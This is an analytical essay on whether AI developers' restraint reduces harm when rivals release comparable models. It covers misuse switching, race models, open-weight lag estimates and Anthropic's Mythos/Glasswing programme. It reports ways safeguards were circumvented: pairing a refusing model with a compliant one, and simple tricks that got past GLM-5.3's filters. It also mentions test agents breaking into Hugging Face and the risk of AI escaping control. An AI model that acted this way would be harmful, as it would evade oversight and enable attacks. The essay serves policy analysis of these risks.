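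Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes criminals and spies who use professional-grade middleware (software that sits between them and the AI service) and automated sign-ups to get anonymous access to the paid versions of leading models. They would have little reason to go to this trouble if a free, unguarded model served them equally well. In February, Google had reported that Xanthorox, an underground service advertised as an independent model, relied on commercial ones. Some criminals who think they have left the guarded models are therefore still using them, and stronger safeguards on those models could hinder them.

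Some attackers, however, do leave when a model refuses. Biasini watched one give up on a restricted model and finish the job with an unrestricted one. Antipov (2026), in *Хакеры массово бойкотируют ChatGPT, Claude и Gemini*, reported in June that hackers were boycotting those three chatbots en masse, but "boycott" seems too strong given what Google had described the month before.

None of these sources can show what share of misusers would switch, the figure that matters most in the earlier estimate of how much harm restraint averts. Companies know how many people they ban, but not how many never used their models or what the banned users did next. Ban figures also leave out anyone running a Chinese model on a home computer. The Cisco logs came mostly from tools such as Claude Code and Gemini, so they too would miss many users of private models.

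OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT in mid-October 2025 to help plan a smear campaign against Sanae Takaichi, soon to become Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later, the same user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT's help. The wider effort had hundreds of staff and ran DeepSeek and Qwen, two Chinese open-weight models, on its own computers.

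The refusal seems to have achieved very little. It may have made the campaign less effective, since the videos OpenAI found had single-digit views and most of the posts got no response. But OpenAI found that the reach of other campaigns' AI-written posts also varied enormously, mostly because of who posted them. The same user kept bringing reports to ChatGPT for editing even though open-weight models were available, so the operation had replaced ChatGPT for only some tasks. OpenAI learned about the campaign through these editing requests.

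### Experts, novices and a well-known open-weight rival

The counterfactual argument is strongest for people like these, who have money, technical staff and a good open-weight model that everyone in their field has heard of. Uren thinks the same is becoming true of hacking in general. He argues that experts can already speed up their attacks with open-weight models, and that keeping dangerous models from bad actors is "an unwinnable battle". He thinks governments should work on improving security instead.

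Uren's main example fits this less well than he suggests. The man who hacked 14 companies was not skilled. He gave vague instructions to two closed commercial models and let them fill in the gaps, and he revealed his name by editing his CV on the computer he was attacking from. Uren says the hacker could now do as much with Qwen 3.6 on his own machine. Perhaps he could, but a slightly worse model would hinder a novice most, because he relies on it for expertise.

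Experts don't always switch either. Guru and colleagues gave their highest possible risk score to the group behind an espionage campaign that broke into government and infrastructure targets in several countries. The group had the skill to build a largely automated attack system, and built it around Claude. Check Point Research describes a single developer who produced VoidLink, advanced malware with more than 88,000 lines of code, in under a week, although the developer's own plan had allowed 30 weeks for three teams. The developer used a paid product from ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, rather than a private model. Both cases date from 2025, and open-weight models have improved since.

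The risk that remains depends partly on how much of the harm experts cause. Suppose 100 people are misusing a company's model. Twenty are experts, each of whom does ten times as much harm as a novice. If the company blocks them all, 90% of the experts switch to a rival's model, but only 40% of the novices do. Half of the misusers have switched (18 experts and 32 novices), but they account for 76% of the harm. A company that judged its safeguards by the number of accounts it banned would greatly overestimate how much harm they had prevented.

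The evidence on whether experts get more out of AI is mixed. Biasini found that the results depended largely on an attacker's existing skill. Novices produced crude tools they couldn't improve, while experts built some "astonishing capabilities". Guru and colleagues found only a weak correlation, 0.28, between technical skill and the rest of their risk score. Both findings could be right, because the score partly reflects what people asked Claude to do and what harm might follow, whereas Biasini was judging what attackers managed to build. If AI is closing the gap between novices and experts, more of the harm will come from the people who find it hardest to switch models.

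### Gains from using two models together

Even a misuser who already has an unguarded model may want a second one. In *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) paired a capable model that refused harmful requests with a weaker one that mostly complied. On one harmful programming task, the most striking pair succeeded 43% of the time, while neither model succeeded more than about 3% of the time alone. The gain was much smaller in another pairing, where the weaker model succeeded about 25% of the time alone and adding the stronger one raised this to 31%. Another AI model judged the results, so the exact percentages are less reliable, but the jump from 3% to 43% is too large to be explained by judging errors.

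More recent evidence comes from real cases of misuse. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that the people it banned were increasingly using several models. For example, one Russian propaganda operation used ChatGPT to write prompts apparently meant for another company's video generator. Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (2025) adds that most of the misusers OpenAI saw were improving their existing methods rather than inventing new ones. These cases show that misusers combine models, but not how much more harm they do as a result.

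Williams and colleagues cite the experiment as a reason to think that two unguarded models are worse than one. It supports this only indirectly, because the stronger model kept its safeguards throughout. It directly shows that a rival's unguarded model can make a guarded one more dangerous. A developer therefore can't assume that its filters contain the risk from its own model, so the safeguards may protect less than they seem to. But if the guarded model still gives misusers something they can't get from the rival's, its developer is adding to the risk, and withholding the model altogether would prevent harm that filters can't.

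### Accidents grow with the number of users

People who want to misuse a restricted model can switch to another, but accidental harm doesn't involve that kind of choice. Someone in a mental health crisis uses the chatbot they already have, and if it encourages a delusion, the existence of a worse chatbot doesn't reduce the harm.

Suppose a rival's weakly safeguarded chatbot has 10 million users and its medical advice seriously injures one in a million of them, so 10 people are hurt. A company with 100 million users then lowers its safeguards to the same standard. Another 100 people are hurt, and the total rises to 110. The total would stay the same only if the company's users had all been using the rival's chatbot already.

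In practice, the marginal-risk clauses matter less here than for misuse. OpenAI's clause applies only to the dangerous abilities its framework tracks, so it wouldn't excuse worse medical advice. But a company that gets used to comparing itself with careless rivals could easily apply the same reasoning to its other products.

### Loss of control

The argument is weakest for the danger that an AI system escapes its developer's control. If two models each have an independent 1% chance of escaping, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99², or 1.99%, nearly double the risk from one model. With ten such models, the chance is 9.6%.

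More generally, if the rival's model has a chance r of causing a loss of control and the company's own has a chance p, the company's model adds p(1 − r) to the total risk. That is negligible compared with p only if the rival's model is almost certain to cause one. Even if r were 50%, the company's model would still add half of p.

The chances may not be independent. If both developers trained their models in similar ways, the models could share a flaw and tend to fail in the same circumstances, so the second would add less risk than the formula implies. Williams and colleagues worry more that the second would add extra risk, because several escaped systems could reinforce each other's harmful behaviour or exchange code and strategies, but nobody knows which effect would be larger.

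The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 came from an OpenAI test. Biasini notes that OpenAI had deliberately relaxed the safeguards for that test. No criminal had chosen those agents over a rival's, so a model from a less careful developer could not have reduced the danger they posed.

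## Whether rules based on rivals weaken everyone's safeguards

Even if a company is right that lowering its own safeguards today would add little to the total risk, the decision can do a lot of damage if other companies respond to it or if everyone keeps making similar decisions. Williams and colleagues describe a sudden version, in which one careless developer gives all the others an excuse at once, and a gradual "boiling frog" version, in which each company adds a little risk to a level that earlier releases have already raised.

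### How small increases add up

Suppose each company may release a model as long as it raises the total risk by no more than 5% over the current level. If the risk starts at 100, the first model can raise it to 105, the second can add 5% of 105, and so on. After twelve releases the risk could reach 100 × 1.05^12, or about 180, an 80% increase, without any company breaking its rule. Six companies that each released two models a year could reach that level in a year.

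If each company had to compare the total risk, including the risk from models already out, with the level before the first release, the total could never go above 105. But the first company could use up the whole allowance and leave nothing for the other eleven releases, which would give companies a reason to hurry. If each company counted only its own model against the fixed baseline, the allowance would never run out, but twelve models could together add 60% for harms that accumulate, such as accidents. So a fixed baseline limits the total only if somebody tracks the risk from all the models across the industry. Williams and colleagues think gradual erosion is especially plausible because no regulator or other body does this.

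A smaller allowance helps less if companies respond by releasing more often. At 2.5% per release, twelve releases add 34%, but twenty-four add 81%.

Nobody can measure a 5% change in the risk of a catastrophe. OpenAI designed its quiz study of ChatGPT Agent to detect only a large effect, so a small one could easily have gone unnoticed. If a true increase of 7% is regularly mistaken for 5%, twelve releases would raise the risk by 125%. These numbers are invented, and better defences could lower the risk at the same time. But whatever the numbers, limiting the increase from each release doesn't limit the total increase.

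### When one developer has weak filters

Suppose developer A blocks 95% of attempts at misuse, B blocks 90% and C blocks only 40%. Each faces 100 attempts, and for now nobody switches models. A and B use C's weak safeguards as a reason to lower their own. OpenAI's marginal-risk clause requires its safeguards to remain "more protective" than the rival's. If A and B followed the same rule, they could lower the share of attempts they block to about 41%.

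| | A blocks | B blocks | C blocks | Successful attempts out of 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 95% | 90% | 40% | 75 |
| A and B stay just above C | 41% | 41% | 40% | 178 |
| A and B remove their filters | 0% | 0% | 40% | 260 |

The condition prevents the outcome in the last row. It also stops companies from undercutting one another, which could otherwise continue until none had filters. But it allows misuse to more than double, and C decides how far the others may drop. If C dropped to 10%, A and B could drop to 11%.

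OpenAI also requires that the change not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, which should rule out the second row unless most misusers would go to C anyway. Suppose everyone A turns away goes to C, and C's filter stops 40% of them. Before the change, 5 of A's 100 misusers succeed with A's model and another 57 with C's, or 62 in all. After it, 59 succeed with A's and about 25 with C's, or 84 in all. This increase is smaller than the earlier one but still about a third, and A's filter would make no difference only if C blocked nobody.

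A company can start a decline in safeguards even if its own policy has no rule based on rivals. Williams and colleagues note that Meta weighs benefits against risks below its critical threshold, which may incline it to release a model with light safeguards. Companies that compare themselves with Meta could then lower theirs.

A and B don't have to follow. Williams and colleagues mention a "trust premium" that careful companies may earn from customers, business partners and recruits. They also present the sudden fall as a possibility and don't claim that it has already happened.

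### Racing to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how far competition could reduce safety even without a clause that permits teams to lower it. In the model, several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. Its AI then works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

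A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if e is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose everyone knows everyone's capability, and the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can overtake only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ, which makes winning worth about s − Δ to it. If it stays behind, it gets s(1 − e). It has no reason to overtake as long as

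s − Δ ≤ s(1 − e), which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e.

The leader can therefore be completely safe if its lead, Δ, is at least as large as the enmity, e. Otherwise, its safety level can be at most Δ/e. With enmity of 0.8, a lead of 0.2 allows a safety level of 0.25, or a 75% chance of disaster, while a lead of 0.6 allows a safety level of 0.75, or a 25% chance.

In the case with the smaller lead, if the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, the second team could overtake with a level just under 0.3. Overtaking would be worth about 0.3 to the second team, compared with 0.1 for staying behind. The leader would then have to cut its safety to get back in front, and the second team would cut again. The cuts stop when the leader's safety level reaches 0.25, because overtaking and staying behind are then both worth 0.05 to the second team. This can happen even if neither team is reckless, as long as they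 are close and neither is willing to lose.

Armstrong and colleagues then average over many possible races. They draw each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. The larger μ is, the more skill matters compared with cutting corners. Their formulas give these chances of disaster when enmity is 0.8:

| What each team knows | Two teams, μ = 1 | Five teams, μ = 1 | Two teams, μ = 4 |
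|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 38% | 75% | 0% |
| Only its own | 63% | 80% | 7% |
| Everyone's | 59% | 79% | 19% |

More teams usually means more danger. When every team's capability is public, the danger rises because the best two of five teams are likely to be closer in capability than two teams on their own. The exception is when capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own. Then only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team seldom wins against many others.

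The paper is best known for its claim that information makes the race more dangerous. Complete ignorance is the safest case in every column of the table. But a company can't choose to be ignorant of its own abilities, so the practical question is whether companies should reveal their abilities to each other. Openness is slightly safer than secrecy when μ is 1 but clearly more dangerous when μ is 4. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge such exceptions in the text, though not in their summary.

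### What changes under more realistic assumptions

In this model the team with the best score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, gave the weaker of two states some chance of winning by luck. Revealing capabilities then eases the pressure to race if the states discover they are far apart, but leads them to cut corners on safety if they discover they are close. The easing effect is stronger unless a small lead almost guarantees victory, so openness is usually safer than secrecy. This version is more believable than the original because luck plays a large part in research.

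Armstrong and colleagues also assume that only the winner's precautions affect the risk. But today the losing developers sell their models too, and several unsafe models can do harm at once. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the race becomes more dangerous the more the loser's precautions matter, because safety is then partly a public good, and each side relies on the other to provide it.

A larger lead is not always safer either. Emery-Xu and colleagues describe a model by Stafford and others in which a larger lead lowers the risk if enmity between rivals is low but raises it if enmity is high. The original model, in which a larger lead never raises the risk, is therefore a poor reason on its own for helping the leader pull further ahead.

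The least realistic assumption may be that the race has a single finish line. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) note that companies may instead be in a permanent race to stay ahead. They also doubt that being first is always an advantage, since a follower can learn from the leader's research and wait until the market and the regulations are clearer. If being first is worth little, companies have less reason to neglect safety.

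Better safety research may not make AI competition safer, because competitors can use the benefit to move faster. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* asks readers to imagine a breakthrough that makes many AI systems cheap to align, after which companies deploy systems just as risky as before. The group uses a model by Trager and colleagues to explore how that could happen. Cheap computing power can have a similar effect. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) finds that its effect on the safety of a race depends on whether extra computing improves safety faster than it improves performance.

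### Models from 2026

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) removes the finish line from the race. Two firms decide at every moment how fast to develop, while safety research advances at a steady pace. Whenever the leading firm's abilities are ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. If that risk is low, the only stable outcome is for both to race. If it is high, both hold back out of self-interest, without any agreement. In between, both outcomes are stable, so the result depends on what each firm expects of the other. This is similar to the earlier example of two developers that could each make their restraint conditional.

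Secrecy makes holding back harder in this model. A firm that can hide its abilities until it releases a product can build a larger lead before its rival responds, so it has more to gain from cheating. The best-known lesson from Armstrong and colleagues is nearly the opposite, that learning a rival is close gives a firm a reason to cut corners. But that lesson comes from a single race. When the race continues, seeing what a rival is doing also lets a firm respond, which discourages cheating. The AI industry looks more like the continuing race, so companies probably shouldn't take the older result as a reason for secrecy.

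*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a race between three companies as AI goes from automating programming to surpassing human scientists in every field. Each company gains from getting there early, but the others share the danger it creates. The main calculation assumes a 75% chance of catastrophe with three companies racing, taken from a scenario by the AI Futures Project. The chance falls to 53% with two companies and rises to 81% with four or five.

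In Gan's model, if one of three companies almost stops its capability research, the risk falls from 75% to 57%. If all three did the same, it would fall to 6%. Acting alone therefore achieves about 27% of the reduction that a common rule would, even though the two rivals also slow down somewhat. Gan also finds that companies offset part of any improvement in safety research by speeding up. When that research becomes 25% more productive, the risk falls to 66%, rather than the 63% it would reach if the companies kept their old speed. Gan calls the inputs illustrative, so the percentages aren't forecasts. The model also holds each company's spending on safety fixed, so it describes a race in speed better than a race to weaken filters.

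In all these models, it matters how much the competitors fear a catastrophe. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, study two states that must pause or race, where racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. If both fear it enough, each prefers to pause whatever the other does. Racing is most likely when they are almost level. In another case, the leader pauses and the state behind it races, hoping to overtake.

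The older model already allows for a catastrophe being worse than losing, although Roussel and colleagues present this as a departure from it. Its measure of enmity, e, is how bad losing is as a share of how bad a disaster is. If a disaster is four times as bad as losing, e is 0.25, and a lead of 0.2 supports a safety level of 0.8 instead of 0.25. Persuading developers that the danger is real could therefore raise safety as much as widening the gap between them. This is difficult with a precautionary designation, because the developer itself isn't sure how dangerous the model is.

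### How people behave in a race

All of this assumes that competitors calculate well. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of people play a simple race. In each round a player could choose "Safe" and advance one step, or choose "Unsafe", advance one and a half steps and earn a higher immediate payoff. A player who won or tied could suffer a setback, and Unsafe choices raised the chance of this, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

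Players were no more careful when the maximum was 90% than when it was 60%, contrary to the researchers' prediction. Their general attitudes to risk didn't predict their choices either, but they were more likely to choose Unsafe right after their opponent had. Falling behind seemed to have the same effect, though that result was less reliable and reached statistical significance in only one of the two fullest analyses.

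This is some evidence that safeguards can erode suddenly, since people copied unsafe behaviour without any rule allowing it. It is weak evidence about companies. The researchers looked for these patterns only after their predictions had failed, and the players risked only their own winnings. A company has lawyers, regulators and a safety team, and its mistakes can hurt everyone else.

### What makes cooperation more likely

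Askell and colleagues, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, list five conditions that help companies cooperate on safety. Cooperation is easier when companies trust each other, when they gain a lot if everyone cooperates, and when they lose a lot if nobody does. It is also easier when a company loses little by cooperating while others don't, and gains little by taking advantage of others that do.

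A company with a marginal-risk clause can relax its safeguards in response to a careless rival, so it loses fewer customers to that rival. The rival also gains less from being careless, because its product is no longer the only one that rarely interrupts users. In theory, this could discourage the rival from weakening its safeguards in the first place. Fudenberg and Koh show that the threat of a future race can lead firms to hold back now.

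But neither OpenAI nor Anthropic presented its clause as a threat, and it would be a strange threat, since much of the harm would fall on the public. The clauses also damage trust, because each company knows that the others' promises may lapse as soon as one developer is careless or somebody wrongly concludes that it is.

Drug companies also profit from reaching the market early, yet they don't generally compete by making their medicines less safe. Askell and colleagues think this is most likely because regulation, liability and customers penalize companies in established industries for their failures, which raises the "bottom" to a level most people accept. In the example with three developers, a legal minimum of 85% would force C to improve and leave A and B with nothing to respond to. As a result, 30 of the 300 attempts would succeed instead of 75.

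The White House accord that six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026 could be a step towards a minimum like this. Gan notes that the companies agreed to outside audits and regular meetings to set safety standards, but that the accord is voluntary and has no penalties.

### Whether a stricter rule would last

The best argument for taking rivals into account is that a rule that ignores them may not last. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), which warned of "risk creep", also warns that a fixed baseline could handicap a careful developer and be "unsustainable" without industry-wide or international standards. One strict commitment that didn't last was Anthropic's promise to pause, which it dropped in February 2026.

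How much this matters depends on how likely the strict rule is to fail and on what replaces it. Suppose a strict rule keeps a filter at 95% while it lasts, but the filter falls to 20% if the company abandons the rule. A flexible rule that reliably keeps the filter at 70% is better on average unless the strict rule has more than a two-in-three chance of surviving. But if the company lowers the filter to 41%, the lowest level the flexible rule allows, the strict rule is better if its chance of surviving is more than 28%.

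The fall to 20% may be too pessimistic, since Anthropic kept its filters against biological weapons when it gave up its promise to pause. A company that abandons the hardest part of a strict rule may keep the easier parts, which makes strict rules less risky.

The Frontier Model Forum suggests a compromise in which developers promise to be at least as strict as the current "ecosystem baseline" and share enough information for others to check. This could fail in the same gradual way as the 5% rule. The average of 95%, 90% and 40% is 75%. If A and B both relax to that level, the average falls to 63%, and if they relax to the new average, it falls to 56%. Repeating this moves them toward C's 40%, even though neither ever falls below the average.

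A fixed floor would avoid this. A company could reserve the right to relax its filters because of rivals, but never below, say, 80%. If A and B both dropped to that floor, 100 of the 300 attempts would succeed, compared with 178 under the "more protective" condition alone. The floor would also face commercial pressure, but less than a rule requiring 95% whatever rivals did, because keeping it would cost the company less.

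## How long rivals take to reach the same capability

How much harm a developer prevents by restricting a dangerous model depends partly on how long a rival takes to offer a comparable one. Several groups now measure such lags, mostly for open-weight models. Their figures for 2026 range from about two to seven months because they test different abilities and start counting from different dates.

### How to count a lag

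The usual method is to count back from the day an open-weight model's parameters became public to the release of the first closed model (one that people can use only through its developer) that scored at least as high. Raschka (2026) does this in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, using an index by the testing firm Artificial Analysis that puts old and new models on one scale. On this measure, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was level with Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic had released 64 days earlier. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind when it came out, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo was 175.

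Raschka also puts Kimi 93 days behind, or about three months. That figure is the age of Fable 5.1's score on 3 December, and it grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model comes out. The gap is arguably shorter, because Moonshot began selling access to Kimi on 23 October and promised the weights by 4 November, according to Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*. Anyone willing to use Moonshot's own service could therefore have had the model 52 days after Fable 5.1.

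The lag for this one pair of models is 52, 64 or 93 days, depending on the measure. A developer deciding whether to hold a model back wants to know when misusers will first get a comparable model with weak safeguards. For that purpose, the lag is 64 days if Moonshot blocks misusers from its service and 52 days if it doesn't.

All three figures are probably too low as forecasts, because the method counts only the models that open-weight developers have already matched. On 3 December the best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368 and Kimi scored 337, and nobody yet knows how long that gap will take to close. Raschka adds that laboratories may have reached these scores earlier with private models. If Anthropic had a model as good as Fable 5.1 two months before it released one, the real lag was four months.

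### Why the lag for hacking is longer

Lee and Barry (2026), in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, measured the hacking ability of AI models for the research group Epoch AI. The best open-weight model in their comparison, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier.

The difference from Raschka's figure is partly due to timing, because Epoch AI published its result on 16 October, before anyone could download Kimi K3.1 Pro. But Epoch AI also finds a shorter lag when it measures general ability with an index that combines many benchmarks. On that index, the most capable open-weight models have trailed by an average of four months since January. Epoch AI's estimate in October 2025 was about three months, according to the summaries in its *Open-weight models*.

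Rivals may find it harder to catch up on hacking tests because some of them involve long chains of steps. In July, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published a comparison titled *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* On 70 short security tasks, GLM-5.2, which Z.ai had released in June, did about as well as the best closed models from four months before. AISI also tested it on an imitation company network, where a full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as a closed model from nearly seven months before. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has few such networks and can't tell whether a model stalls because it is bad at hacking or bad at long plans.

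The measured lag also depends on whether the tests are public. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and puts the lag at four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can train for a public test, on purpose or by accident, so public tests may understate how far behind a follower is.

Hacking does not always lag further behind than other abilities, and a rival that focuses on it can close that gap first. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found GLM-5.2 similar overall to a closed model from December 2025 but similar in hacking to one from February 2026. Z.ai then trained GLM-5.3 specifically to find flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

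For a developer worried about hacking, the relevant estimates are those for hacking ability, which AISI puts at four to seven months and Epoch AI at six to seven. A general index mostly reflects abilities that don't endanger anyone, so it is a fair guide to how soon customers will have an alternative but a poor one to when criminals will. Neither Raschka's figure nor Lee and Barry's gives a lag for biological weapons, and there is no good reason to assume that this lag matches either figure.

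AISI's work also suggests that attackers may prefer the follower's model once it is available. A full attempt on the imitation network cost roughly $85 with Anthropic's models, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with a model from DeepSeek. The DeepSeek model didn't get as far, but an attacker could make dozens of attempts for the same money.

### Closed rivals catch up sooner

The leading closed developers often have similarly capable models. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reported on 23 October that models from Anthropic and OpenAI tied for first on Epoch AI's general index, and that Google's Gemini 4 Argon tied with another Anthropic model just behind them. The lag between these three companies can be a few weeks or nothing.

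The short lag between American companies affects how much business a cautious developer loses, because its customers can go to any rival with a good product. Misusers need a model with weak safeguards. If other closed developers guard their models about as well, that is usually an open-weight model, so the benefit of restraint depends on the longer lag to open weights. A gap of a few months or weeks between American companies therefore doesn't prove that restraint achieves nothing, unless the next company's safeguards are weak.

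Biasini's logs of attackers' tools suggested that safeguards against hacking did little on any platform. To the extent that this is true, a closed rival is as useful to a criminal as an open-weight one, so the relevant lag for criminal use is the time until the first rival of either kind catches up.

### GPT-2 in 2019

When Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, Reddit commenters compared it to GPT-2 (InfoQ, 2026). GPT-2 was the first well-known language model that a company held back because of what people might do with it.

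OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. The model could continue almost any passage of text in a plausible style, and OpenAI feared that people would use it for fake news, spam and impersonation. It published a paper and released the smallest of four versions, which had 124 million parameters, but withheld the largest, which had 1.5 billion. OpenAI acknowledged that other researchers could reproduce its results. It hoped mainly to limit who would do so at first and to give the field time to discuss the risks. It released the two middle versions in May and August, and the largest on 5 November.

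Others were soon able to copy GPT-2. In June 2019 Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, announced that he had built his own version and would publish it, but he changed his mind after talking to OpenAI and others. By August OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, none of which had released a full-size model. On 22 August Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two recent graduates of Brown University, released one that they estimated cost about $50,000 to train. One reason they gave was that their replication was not unique, which is a form of the argument that withholding a model achieves little if others will release a similar one.

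The lag was 189 days, just over six months, and ended when the most willing of several groups released its model. OpenAI withheld its own full version for another 75 days.

In November OpenAI reported that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse, although outside researchers had found that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to produce propaganda. In a survey by researchers at Cornell, people rated the full model's text 6.91 out of 10 for credibility, only slightly above the 6.72 for the version released in August. OpenAI had also built a detector that recognised the full model's text about 95% of the time, but considered it too unreliable to use alone. OpenAI concluded that coordinating with other groups was difficult but possible, and presented the staged release as an experience that later developers could learn from.

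The case is nearly useless as a test of how much harm restraint prevents, because there was so little harm to prevent. OpenAI's worry looked overblown even after anyone could download the model. The nine months did produce research, including the survey and the detector. OpenAI might have got most of that by giving researchers the model privately and waiting for less time, but it would have been hard to know in February that the danger was small.

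### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Mythos Preview is a better test because the danger was more concrete and defenders could do something about it. The model could find flaws in software and, without human help, build working attacks that exploited them. Anthropic announced it on 7 April 2026, together with Project Glasswing, the programme that gave chosen organisations access.

Anthropic said in *Project Glasswing* that the aim was to give defenders "a head start". The launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Cisco, Google, Microsoft, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, which supports a great deal of free software. Nearly 50 partners took part at first, and Anthropic later invited about 150 more, according to Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners*.

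A rival to Anthropic's Mythos Preview appeared almost at once. That April, Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, both closed models, showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had ever recorded. By June, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026), OpenAI had made its specialised GPT-5.5-Cyber more capable and more permissive, and it beat Anthropic's newer Mythos 5 on key benchmarks. Axios adds that researchers could already find many of the same bugs without such models. A security firm called Aisle claimed that its own AI agents did better than Mythos in several tests.

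On the simplest version of the counterfactual argument, the restriction had failed within weeks. But the argument depends on the rival having weaker safeguards, and OpenAI did not release its best hacking model to everyone. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* says both companies require organisations to register before using the models most capable of building attacks. It contrasts this with Z.ai, which held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks of safety testing and then let anyone download them.

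Anthropic treats the release of GLM-5.3 as the end of the head start. In the company's *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) write that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, is strong at building complete attacks by itself. In their simulated tests, simple tricks got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, while the same tricks failed against Claude models with safeguards. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, which developed GLM-5.3, and benefits from making its rival look reckless. But CAISI's own assessment, published twelve days earlier, ranked GLM-5.3 as the most capable open-weight model for hacking.

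| Date in 2026 | What became available | Days since 7 April |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Mythos Preview, to chosen partners | 0 |
| April | GPT-5.5, with a comparable jump in AISI's tests | Under 24 |
| 14 August | GLM-5.3, to vetted security partners | 129 |
| About 28 August | GLM-5.3's weights, to anyone | About 143 |
| 4 November | Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights, to anyone | 211 |

The dates are more certain than whether GLM-5.3 fully matched Mythos Preview. Counting Epoch AI's six to seven months back from mid-October gives a date between mid-March and mid-April, around when Mythos Preview was announced. Counting back from GLM-5.3's release gives a date in the winter, before Mythos Preview existed. There is stronger evidence for the later match between Kimi K3.1 Pro and Mythos 5. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published in December, calls Kimi the first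 open-weight model to reach that level, based on tests on three new and better defended imitation networks. Anthropic had released Mythos 5 in June, so that lag was about five months.

The head start therefore lasted between five and seven months. Uren's claim in June that open-weight progress had already made the debate about Mythos moot was about two months premature. The best open-weight model AISI tested that summer matched closed models from February at most. AISI warned that this result did not predict whether open-weight developers would repeat April's jump, though they later did.

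### What defenders did with the head start

Finding flaws went quickly. Fasano and colleagues report that the partners found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software. Anthropic also scanned open-source software, and by 8 October it had more than 29,000 suspected flaws. Anthropic acknowledges in *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) that its staff had checked only about 6,000 of them by hand.

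Fixing went slowly. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of the flaws it has found in free software, and the security firm VulnCheck reviewed the edition of 2 November. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 37,966 findings, of which Anthropic had made 7,349 public and marked just 217 as fixed. Only 15 of the fixes dated from the previous eight weeks, a period in which Anthropic added nearly 12,000 findings. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, gives the rest of the breakdown:

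| Status in the public part of the ledger | Number |
|---|---|
| Marked fixed | 217 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 4,866 |
| Not yet reported | 193 |
| Duplicates | 1,654 |
| Withdrawn | 419 |

After seven months, maintainers had fixed about 4% of the flaws, excluding duplicates and withdrawn reports. Maintainers are often volunteers, and some of the reports they received were wrong. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, received 45 reports from Anthropic. By early November he had reviewed 34 and found that 19 were not security flaws and six were minor.

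The ledger doesn't fully support VulnCheck's description of the result as "a staggering failure". *Glasswing* (2026), from the German site KIberblick, points out that the ledger covers only free software. If Microsoft or Cisco finds a flaw in its own product and quietly repairs it, the repair isn't recorded there. These companies were the main recipients of Mythos Preview, so the ledger leaves out what may be the larger part of the programme.

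Anthropic's ledger also seems to lag behind the actual fixes. VulnCheck traced 442 published flaws to Anthropic, about twice the 217 the ledger marked as fixed, and organisations usually publish a flaw once there is a fix for it. By the end of November, Anthropic was reporting 629 confirmed fixes among 5,087 flaws in 680 projects, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026). That is still only about 12%, and part of the rise from 217 four weeks earlier is probably due to bookkeeping, since Anthropic updates the ledger in occasional large batches.

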